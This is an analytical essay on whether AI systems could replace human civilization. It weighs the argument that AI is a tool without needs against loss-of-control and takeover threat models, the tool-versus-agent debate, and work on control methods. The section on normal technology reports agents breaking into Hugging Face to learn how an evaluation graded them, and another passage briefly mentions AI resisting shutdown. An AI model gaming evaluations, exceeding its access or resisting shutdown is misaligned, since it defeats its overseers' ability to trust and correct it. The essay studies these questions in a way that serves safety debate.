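# Could an AI civilization replace human civilization? The argument that AI systems are tools without needs

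## The question, and the argument that AI is only a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people use their minds for, such as holding a conversation, writing software or planning a journey. Since the nineteenth century, a few writers have proposed that machines might succeed humans as the leading power on Earth. The question today is whether AI systems could replace human civilization, meaning that they would continue and run an advanced society, with its power stations, factories and laboratories, in which people are gone or no longer matter to how it works.

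Some philosophers and AI researchers think AI will not replace human civilization because an AI system is a tool. They argue that people give it its goals and that it has no stake in its own survival, so it has no reason to push anyone aside. Critics reply that survival helps with almost any goal, whoever set it, or that competition may favour systems that happen to persist. Others think people's own choices could lead to human civilization being replaced, even if AI systems want nothing.

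The word "replace" is more commonly used about jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over people's present roles while sovereign states, labour and capital go on much as before, with people still in the economy, "if only as consumers". But if machines did every job and people still decided what the machines were for, human civilization would continue. Conversely, machines would not have to match people at everything to replace human civilization.

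### Language models, agents and goals

Most of the present dispute is about large language models and the programs that developers build around them. A large language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from an enormous amount of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it makes a mistake. In the second, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a correct answer in mathematics, and penalise the rest. Developers choose what to reward, but they do not write the resulting behaviour themselves, and it sometimes surprises them.

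An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software or machines, without a person directing each step. Developers make one by giving a model tools (a memory, a web browser, control of a computer) and code that connects them. The user states a goal in ordinary language. An agent told to book the cheapest trip to Lisbon will search, compare prices, fill in the forms and pay.

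Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal. When an AI agent books a trip for a user, logging in to the airline's website is instrumental to the booking. The booking looks final because it is the last step in the agent's plan, but it is instrumental for the user, who wants the ticket in order to see her sister. Much of the disagreement over whether agents are tools is about how far to follow this chain of purposes. Those who regard agents as tools follow it until it ends in a person. Their critics stop at the end of the agent's own plan, because that part determines what the agent does next.

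### Four outcomes

Talk of AI "taking over" runs together four outcomes that need separate treatment.

The first possibility is that people die out and nothing replaces them. For example, somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, and the computers run until the power fails. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described how he and two colleagues looked for ways in which AI could kill every human being. They concluded that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve, but they could not rule it out. They found that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination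 of germs might kill close to 100 per cent, but something would still have to reach the communities that shut themselves away. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

In the second outcome, which is the plainest form of replacement, people die out and AI systems carry on. This requires what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with the machines, factories and power they need to keep copying themselves if every person died.

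The third is that people survive but lose control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Opinions differ on how near this is. The Report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judges that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports "some early signs" that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, but plausible enough to justify continued monitoring. These judgments differ less than they seem to, because a risk may be worth monitoring even if current systems can't yet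 cause it.

Whether losing control amounts to being replaced depends on what people still do. If society cannot run without them, they still matter to how it works, even though they no longer control it. The third outcome also need not be final. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, points out that an AI that had permanently escaped control would not need to act quickly. A plan for extinction that looks hopeless over a decade might look feasible over a million years.

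In the fourth outcome, people deliberately hand over to AI. It differs from the others in how it begins, and could end with people dead, retired or ignored. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas of letting AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum, and mentions an attempt in 2015 to found a religion, Way of the Future, devoted to a godhead based on AI. The movement has since become more respectable. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI could be just a tool, the organiser told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. *The human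 biological advantage over AI* (2025) considers the idea that stepping aside for something more capable might seem unselfish, and rejects it as an abdication of human responsibility.

### Butler and Moravec

The idea of a mechanical successor to humans is older than the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in the colony. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machines, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. In the preface to *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, Butler said the letter was the part of the book he wrote first.

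It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this (the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine). But his letter, the earliest version of the idea, already grants that machines want nothing and cannot manage alone, and holds that they will rule anyway. He gives them "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants", and they come to rule because people find it worthwhile to feed and improve them. Butler wrote that machines cannot reproduce or repair themselves, and that without mankind they would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or even worse. He inferred that they would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. Because the machines would still need people to tend them, this would be a loss of control but not yet replacement. Butler thought that machines might in time have reproductive organs of their own, since people would gladly supply them.

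Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the idea into a forecast. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he pictured a "postbiological" world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not think this a sad ending. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that four generations of robots, a decade each, would lead from machines with the brainpower of a reptile to machines that reason like people by about 2040. Robot companies would then do all the essential work, taxes on those companies would fund a pension for everyone, and human voters would keep the robots in bondage. He thought nobody need feel bad about this, because "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role".

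Up to this point Moravec's robots are entirely tools. Companies then set up divisions in space to escape taxes and do dangerous research, and some of the parent firms fail. The divisions they leave behind are far from customers and voters, so they rewrite themselves as they please, and competition determines which of them survive. Neighbouring divisions are likely to use any that falls behind as raw material, and they may do the same to people who remain on Earth.

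Moravec's dates deserve little weight. Moravec (1998) recalled in the preface to a later book that in 1978 he had suggested a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he put it forty years off, on a cheaper computer, and in 1998 he again put it forty years off. The mechanism does not depend on these dates, because it requires only that systems can alter themselves and that nobody is left to object.

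### The argument in six premises

The case against replacement is usually made in fragments, a remark about instinct here and a comparison with hammers there. Put together, the fragments come to six premises:

1. AI systems are tools, and their goals come from people.
2. They have no needs of their own.
3. What has no needs has no motive to survive, to gather resources or to displace anyone.
4. AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repair.
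5. A civilization has purposes of its own, and tools lack them.
6. Only something with a motive to replace people would replace them.

The conclusion is that AI systems will not replace human civilization.

In this argument, a tool is a thing that people make and use for their own purposes and that has no purposes itself. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calls a system "allotelic" if its users set its goals from outside. A need, in premise 2, means an intrinsic need, which is something a system must have for its own good or continued existence and not merely to be useful to someone else. A telephone "needs" charging only because its owner wants to make calls, and staying flat forever would not be bad for the telephone itself.

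The premises form three arguments, each of which would support a version of the conclusion without the other two.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 make up the route from lack of motive. AI systems have no needs, so they have no motive to displace anyone, and only something with such a motive would do it. Premises 2, 3 and 6 are enough for this conclusion, and premise 1 makes premise 3 believable. A being without needs might still pursue something for its own sake, such as out of curiosity, and find people in the way. That possibility is ruled out if every goal an AI system has is borrowed from a person. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun take this route when they argue that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that machines have no such history.

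This line of argument addresses takeovers that the machines themselves begin. It is much weaker against the fourth outcome, in which the motive belongs to people. Premise 6 requires the replacer to have a motive, but an AI system would not need one if people gave it control of the world. A defender can amend the premise to require only that somebody has a motive, but the many people at the New York symposium who wanted the replacement to happen would satisfy that requirement.

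The argument from lack of independence rests almost entirely on premise 4. If AI systems stop when people stop maintaining them, then machines that killed everyone would soon stop too, and the second outcome would become the first. The premise is true at present. But to show that AI systems *could not* replace people, the premise would have to be that they will always depend on people, which is a prediction about factories and robots that no definition of a tool can settle. Butler accepted the dependence and expected it to end. Even while it lasts, it guarantees only that people are needed, not that they have any say, just as a ship's engine depends on stokers who do not choose the port.

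The route from lack of purpose combines premise 5 with the claim in premise 1 that AI systems are tools. Someone who takes this route can concede nearly everything else, even that people might vanish while the power stations kept running and robots kept making robots. On this view, what remained would be a very large automatic process, and human civilization would have ended without a successor. The distinction may seem a quibble to anyone worried about extinction, since the people are dead either way. It matters more to those who would hand over willingly, because they want an heir, and if premise 5 is true there would be nobody to inherit.

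A critic therefore has to answer all three routes. An experiment in which an AI system resists being switched off is evidence against the first, but it does not show that the system could supply itself with chips. A fully automatic chip factory would weaken the second, but it would not explain why a machine would want to get rid of its customers. Even both together would not establish that the result was a civilization. A critic can save the most effort by attacking premise 1, because if AI systems can have purposes of their own, the routes from motive and from purpose are both weaker.

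Someone who defends the argument also has to say which conclusion they are defending. Its three versions conclude that AI systems would not try to replace people, that they could not do it if they tried, or that whatever they achieved would not count as replacing human civilization. Someone who starts with the first claim and moves to the third when challenged is now defending a different claim, and has conceded that everybody might die.

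### Xie's version: destruction without replacement

Most of these premises appear in some form in the work of Sherman Xie, who teaches in the school of management at Zhejiang University of Technology in Hangzhou. In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (2025), Xie defends both claims in the title on two main grounds.

The first is that AI is only a small part of the technology of automation. Xie describes an automated system as having a control centre that runs the algorithms, sensors that collect data and actuators that carry out instructions. A language model is one part of the control centre. It works in "virtual space" and cannot directly affect the real world. Developing it also takes computing power, data, money and scarce talent, which people have to provide. This argument is related to premise 4.

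The second ground is that AI has instrumental rationality but lacks value rationality, terms that go back to the sociologist Max Weber. Instrumental rationality is skill in finding means to a fixed end, and value rationality is acting from a conviction that something is worth doing for its own sake. Xie argues that AI executes the programs people give it and cannot ask who it is or where it is going, so it is "essentially no different" from the stone axes and bows of the Stone Age. From this he gets premise 1. He also gets something close to premise 5, because he considers human feeling, morality and cooperation vital to civilization.

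Xie gives the least support to premise 2. The needs he mentions are people's spiritual and cultural needs, which he says AI cannot satisfy. He says almost nothing about whether an AI system has needs of its own, or what follows about its motives if it has none. That part of the argument comes from writers who start from biology.

Much of the rest of Xie's argument is a list of human abilities that he says AI lacks: intuition, humour, dexterity, common sense and real innovation. Such claims go out of date quickly, and Xie submitted the paper in October 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that browse the web, make purchases online and control robots, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is confined to virtual space. (The Report also records wide agreement among experts that AI could not yet do useful housework, so his point about dexterity has held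 up better.) More important, a list of present shortcomings cannot support the word "never", which Xie uses. At one point he says only that AI cannot replace people "in a short period", and the list supports no more than that. It also confuses the two senses of replacement. If a machine cannot stand in for a person in every activity, that is a reason to think some jobs are safe, but it leaves open whether machines could run a society of another kind. Xie also argues that AI is only a small part of automation, but a small part can control the rest, as the brain does in the body.

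The distinction in Xie's title, between destroying and replacing, is sounder than much of the rest of his paper. He compares AI to atomic, hydrogen and neutron bombs, and a bomb can destroy a city but cannot replace it. A tool can destroy if its user is wicked or careless enough, but on Xie's view it would need ends of its own to replace human civilization. So even if the argument that AI is only a tool succeeds completely, it doesn't show that AI is safe, and Xie does not claim that it does. He closes with a letter to teachers that appears in a book by the psychologist Haim Ginott. The letter's writer, a concentration camp survivor, recalls gas chambers built by learned engineers.

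He says little, however, about how the destruction would happen, and Vermeer's analysis raises a problem for his argument. Vermeer's team listed four things that an AI would need to do to wipe out humankind. It would have to set itself that objective, gain control of the physical systems that do the killing, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and carry on without human support once society began to collapse, because killing the survivors would take further work. Under premises 3 and 4, a tool can't do the first or the last. A human user could supply the objective. The upkeep is harder, since the people who kept the machines running would be among the dying, and a tool that depends on them would be likely to stop while some people were still alive. This reply is weaker for the greenhouse gases, because once somebody had released enough of them, they would stay in the air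 for hundreds or thousands of years even if every machine had stopped.

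## What a tool is, and whether an AI agent is still one

Calling something a tool can mean that people made it for a purpose, that it works under a person's direction, or that it has no goals guiding its own conduct. All three are true of a hammer, and premise 1, that AI systems are tools whose goals come from people, assumes that they are always true together. The evidence for the premise is mostly that people made the systems, since engineers build them and companies sell them. But the conclusion it has to support, that AI systems would not act against people, is about whether the systems have goals that guide their own conduct.

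In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) recalled a dinner party at which another guest told him that AI could never escape its makers' control because a machine was just a tool. Tivy asked what would happen if the man got into a fight with his tool. The guest reacted as though Tivy had asked about fighting a rake. Nobody will ever have to fight a rake because it has nothing inside it that could oppose anyone, not because people manufacture it.

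### Hammers, dogs and slaves

A thermostat is a more complicated case than a hammer. The householder chooses a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and switches the boiler on or off to reach that temperature, even when nobody is watching. Most people would still call it a tool, and reasonably so, because its "goal" is a single number that anyone can change by turning a dial, and it has only one way of reaching it. Having goals is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many means a system can choose among and how easily a person can change its goals.

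Something made for a purpose can still have goals of its own. People breed and train guard dogs to protect property, but a guard dog also wants food, which is why a burglar might bring it meat. Being made for a purpose also doesn't guarantee that anybody is in charge. A guard dog can run away from its owner, and a child whose parents had them to take over the family farm may choose a different career.

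AI is often compared to companies, which founders set up to make money but which can pursue targets that no single employee chose, long after the founders have died. The comparison shows that something people made can outlast the purposes they made it for. It is less informative about a machine that does its own planning, because people make a company's decisions, and the company would do nothing if all its staff and directors left.

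Aristotle called the slave a living tool. No craftsman makes a slave, but a slave is a tool in the sense of use because he works under a master's direction. He also has the same goals as other people, and very often wants to be free. Aristotle partly admitted this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he allowed that a master could be friends with a slave as a man, though not as a slave. In the *Politics* he remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. He was imagining something that does a slave's work without a slave's mind, and people who regard AI agents as tools believe engineers have built roughly that. But the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

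Premise 1 also claims that an AI system's goals come from people, and Bruiger (2018) defends a version of this claim in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* He argues that an organism mainly produces itself, whereas a tool produces something else that is useful to its makers. In his view, unless an AI system maintained itself as organisms do, it would reflect only its programmers' priorities, and "its goals" would be shorthand for theirs.

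This fits a large language model, whose developers did not write its behaviour, less well than it fits a program whose developers wrote every rule. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a post on a discussion forum, asks what would differ inside the machine between a tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with the same one. Even if every goal does come from a person, that source alone would make no difference inside the machine. Evolution gave people hunger, and they still act on it. A system can be "allotelic", with goals set from outside, and act on those goals as steadily as if they were its own.

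Bruiger himself does not think a tool can become indefinitely capable and stay a tool. People want a system that exceeds their abilities and needs no supervision, but they also want it to remain under their control. He suspects that the margin for having both is narrow and unstable.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Even if being made by people doesn't keep a system free of goals, a suitable design might. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was reviewing an institute concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He complained that the institute's arguments took for granted that an AGI would be an agent.

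Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking him would serve. Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would most increase some quantity, P, given the existing data. The agent then carries out A, while the tool only explains A to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Since no instruction tells the tool to make P as large as possible, Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. He believed the tool should be "our default picture" of AGI, because practically all software could already run this way.

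The tool and the agent do the same calculation, which is the difficult part. Anyone with the tool can turn it into the agent by replacing the instruction to explain with an instruction to act, so safety depends on people choosing not to. Karnofsky had heard the objection that developers would build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that this would be shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

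The tool itself might recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, supposes that somebody asks a tool for the best plan that his resources allow. Those resources include the tool, which may be far better at the job than anyone he could hire, so an honest answer could be to put the tool in charge. Despite the post's title, this argument does not require the tool to want anything.

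The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the fullest reply to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system needs 90 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person needs ten minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If a later system prepares the same work in nine minutes, the approval takes more than half of the total time, and dropping it more than doubles the speed. As AI systems get faster, requiring a person's approval therefore slows the work by a larger proportion.

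Checking may also stop being worth much. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves the programs suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Drivers who always follow a route planner have likewise stopped checking it, and when enough drivers follow it, its advice changes the traffic it was only supposed to describe, much as direct action would.

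Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful, because they can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to spend on a problem. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can act as a tool by only communicating. As Gwern notes, the proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. It also doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is.

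The history of language models counts partly against Gwern here. They acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is a very passive form of training, and developers built agents from them only afterwards. In 2023, when *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* examined whose forecast had held up, chatbots were far more general than route planners and hardly acted at all. But Gwern had also noticed that GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents because the text it learned from is full of them. This undermines Karnofsky's division between tools and agents.

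The economic argument was right about what people would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are making their systems into agents because users want agents. Karnofsky's own view had also shifted somewhat. He once guessed that AI experts were unconcerned about the risks because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind, but he gave up that guess after getting to know the field better (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*).

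### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that people would build agents but denied that advanced AI had to centre on them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world in which very advanced AI takes the form of a large collection of services, each with a limited job. One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can grow to cover nearly anything people want done, without any single system pursuing a grand aim of its own. He calls this "comprehensive AI services".

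Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another. If engineers improved the system for quality and efficiency, they would push it to spend its computation on the text, because planning the future of the world would be wasted effort. A system can therefore know a lot about the world without having ambitions to change it. Drexler also treats agents as one kind of product among others, with bounded tasks.

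He also answers the argument from speed. He concedes that in markets and on battlefields, the advantage of quick reactions may lead people to give AI systems control of tactics despite the risks. But he argues that strategic decisions are different, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice before acting on it. If so, people would feel little pressure to hand over the decisions that are most dangerous to hand over. This is a good reply to Gwern's examples, many of which are about speed. It is less reassuring when a strategy emerges from many small choices. A laboratory that lets an AI agent choose its next experiment every day for a year has let the agent influence the direction of its research, even if the director approves a plan each January.

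Developers now sell AI largely as a service. But the same general model may translate a letter and run a software project, so the user's request and the permissions that come with it often limit the service much more than the system's abilities do. Drexler knew that a service's boundaries might fail. He wanted further study of when a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent, and of whether evolutionary pressures could produce strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents.

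His picture still corrects a mistake that both sides make. A system's goals can guide its conduct without covering everything or lasting forever. For example, an AI agent booking a flight has that goal only until it has booked the flight.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the strongest current case that AI can remain a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In the future they describe, control stays mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work is controlling AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes their rejection of "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future".

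They restated the argument in September 2025 in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A technology does good or harm when people deploy it, and a new capability affects society through a long chain of products, habits, workplaces and laws. People can intervene at each link. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI would not remove them by improving its own design.

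The case is stronger than Karnofsky's because it rests on how people use the machine and needs no claim about what goes on inside it. Researchers distinguish alignment, getting a system to aim at what people want, from control, keeping it within limits whatever it aims at. An owner who is unsure of her guard dog's temper can still build a fence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control without alignment is possible, and in the guide they added that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". So they could concede that an agent has some kind of goals and still say it will remain a tool, because people will decide where it works and what it can access.

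The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control is enough to reduce the risk when alignment is missing. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer their critic Scott Alexander point by point, saying that the two sides held different worldviews and mostly talked past each other. That may be true, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about control, and how long control lasts depends partly on the AI system being controlled.

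The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) deals mainly with misuse in its reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It admits that slow adoption of a technology by organisations gives no protection against a criminal, who does not have to wait for them. It proposes making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening the computer defences of hospitals and power grids. In these cases the AI system does what its user asks and the user is the danger, so the reply has little bearing on whether an agent might stop following its user's directions.

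The events of mid-2026 made that question harder to ignore. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss several cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They call themselves cautiously optimistic, but they also write that controlling agents "is not a solved problem" and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in the methods.

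This is a change of tone from a year earlier, when control didn't seem particularly hard. The claim is now that AI can remain a tool only if people keep working to control it. The view was always presented as a prescription as much as a prediction, but the 2026 essay relies more on the prescription. It also weakens premise 1 as a reason for confidence, because an ordinary tool such as a hammer stays a tool without a research programme.

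*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), a Breakthrough Journal article by two sceptics about predictions of technological catastrophe, offers a blunter defence. The writers see little evidence in the Hugging Face case that the agents acted of their own volition. They call agents powerful tools and add that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. They may well be right about volition, if that means something like a conscious will. But premise 1 concerns goals in the sense of whatever steers a system's conduct, and something steered those agents towards Hugging Face.

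### How agents work in 2026

How far agents are still used as tools depends on how long they can work alone and on what people still decide. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the most widely cited measure of how long they can work alone. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a figure of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

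These numbers measure how long the work would take a person, though people often misread them as how long an agent can be left alone. An agent may finish the work much faster. It also fails half the time at this level of difficulty, so anyone who needs reliable results would have to give it shorter tasks or check its work. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks. The figures show that agents can manage much longer chains of steps than they could in early 2025, but they don't show how much supervision those chains need in an ordinary workplace.

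The laboratories' own figures give more detail about supervision, though each company is reporting on its own product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company's systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct this work and still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work too, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

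Humans seem to do a larger share of the work outside the laboratories. Thompson (2026) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any 2022 job from beginning to end. This is compatible with long time horizons, because a job includes noticing what needs doing, finding out what the boss meant and answering for the result, and a test that starts with a clearly written task leaves out most of that.

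People therefore still set the goal and often step in along the way, but the agent chooses most of the subgoals. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may not know in advance which files it will read, which explanations it will try and drop, or what extra software it will install. She can approve each step, but then she loses much of the time she wanted the agent to save, which is a small-scale example of Gwern's argument. In the Hugging Face incident, people had set the task, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen the break-in as a subgoal.

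An AI agent in 2026 is still a tool by origin, although a guard dog is also a tool in that sense. It is mostly a tool in use, since people assign its tasks and can usually stop it, but they direct it more as a manager directs staff than as a carpenter uses a hammer. Its inner organisation is no longer that of a tool in the sense premise 1 requires. While working, the agent chooses among many possible steps according to a goal, and it keeps pursuing that goal for hours despite setbacks. Bruiger could say that the "goal" is shorthand for the user's intentions, but the user did not intend many of the steps and might have forbidden some of them.

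The defender of premise 1 can fall back on the narrower claim that an agent has no goals beyond its current task, and that nothing matters to it once the task is over. A dog that chases a burglar is working for its owner, but it also has a life of its own, in which it gets hungry and can be hurt. An agent may pursue a task just as persistently without having such a life to lose.

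## Needs in living things and in machines

According to Premise 2, AI systems have no needs of their own, yet every data centre needs electricity. The word "need" can mean three things. It can mean a condition of operation, as when servers need current to run. It can mean an intrinsic need, which is something a thing requires for its own good, as when a dog needs water. It can also mean a drive, such as thirst, which is something inside a system that moves it to get what it lacks.

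A healthy dog has all three, but other things can have some without the rest. A candle flame needs wax and air to keep burning, and its heat even helps supply the fuel by melting the wax that climbs the wick. But going out isn't bad for the flame, and when the wax runs low it does nothing to find more. A virus needs a living cell in order to multiply. Natural selection has shaped viruses as thoroughly as it has shaped dogs, but a virus particle outside a cell drifts until it touches one. Whether anything is good or bad for a virus is about as unclear as whether it is alive. A company needs income and usually pursues it energetically, but the effort comes from its staff and shareholders, who would lose their jobs or money if it closed.

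A robot vacuum cleaner stops work when its battery is low and returns to its charger. This simple drive works whether or not anything is good or bad for the robot. A need can also exist without a drive, as when a woman in a coma needs water but does nothing to get it. A language model on its own seems to need things only in the sense that it depends on them. It runs on chips and electricity, but nothing in the process that turns a prompt into a reply monitors the power supply.

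Premise 3 is that anything without needs has no motive to survive. Most of the arguments for premise 2 are meant to show that AI systems have no good of their own. But a motive that explains what a machine does has to be a drive, and the vacuum cleaner has a drive to recharge without having a good of its own. So even if those arguments succeeded completely, they would not show that AI systems have no motive to survive.

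### Self-production and the risk of death

The most developed case for reserving intrinsic needs to living things starts with the cell. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, for what they thought set living systems apart. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoietic Machine* reproduces their definition. In plain terms, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that make the system's own components. Those components keep the same processes running and mark the system off from its surroundings as a single thing. In a cell, enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to work. A car factory is not autopoietic, because the cars it makes do not rebuild the factory.

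In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis involves self-production and intrinsic instability. They reject the view of some readers that it is a kind of regulation, of the sort the cyberneticist Ross Ashby studied. That view draws on the fact that a thermostat also keeps something steady, but a thermostat stays intact when it stops regulating the room, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart.

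Maturana and Varela at first called living systems purposeless machines and did not conclude that organisms have needs. The idea that an organism has something at stake comes mainly from the philosopher Hans Jonas, and Varela adopted it only near the end of his life.

Jonas began with metabolism, the exchange of matter between an organism and its environment. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas* explains that because of this exchange, the matter in an organism is there only temporarily. Unlike a stone, an organism remains itself only by taking in new matter. According to Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines*, Jonas understood metabolism as an activity that an organism must keep up to stay alive. The organism doesn't depend on any particular matter but always needs more, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom".

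In a 1952 essay, Jonas used the idea against cybernetics, the science of self-regulating systems. Suppose a human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is the pilot's. Jonas denied that replacing the pilot with a device that senses the ship and adjusts the rudder would give the torpedo a purpose of its own, because nothing in it needs to hit the ship or cares whether it does. This is persuasive about whose purpose the torpedo serves, but it doesn't make the torpedo any less dangerous to the ship's crew.

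Later writers in this tradition emphasize precariousness, the fact that a life can fail at any moment. They argue, roughly, that an organism's parts are always breaking down and only the organism's own activity replaces them. If that activity stops for long, the organism dies, and nobody can start it again. Events are therefore good or bad for the organism because they help it to continue or threaten to end it. A computer, by contrast, can stay off for a year and start up again unharmed. A language model is even less precarious, since it consists largely of numbers that its owner can store in several places.

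Fragility alone does not make anything good or bad for a thing. A soap bubble may burst at any moment, but bursting is not bad for the bubble. The argument has to rely on the fact that organisms maintain themselves, and this makes the contrast with machines less sharp. Chips and power supplies also wear out, though over years instead of minutes, and people currently replace them. If machines replaced them, the data centre as a whole would begin to look more like an organism, although the model running inside it might not.

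Jonas had another reason for drawing the line at life. He thought physics alone could never reveal that organisms have needs, and that people recognise need in other creatures because they know it in themselves: "life can be known only by life". This may explain how people can tell that a starfish is hungry, but it gives no method for deciding whether an unfamiliar machine has needs, since people would have to judge the machine by its resemblance to themselves. The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio offer a better test, which an outside observer can apply: a system has needs if its parts maintain one another and so maintain the whole. Present AI systems fail this test, but it does not require a system to be made of carbon or cells.

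### Heylighen's argument from evolution

Francis Heylighen makes the fullest recent case that AI systems have no needs. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), he combines autopoiesis with natural selection to explain where preferences come from and why he thinks language models have none of their own.

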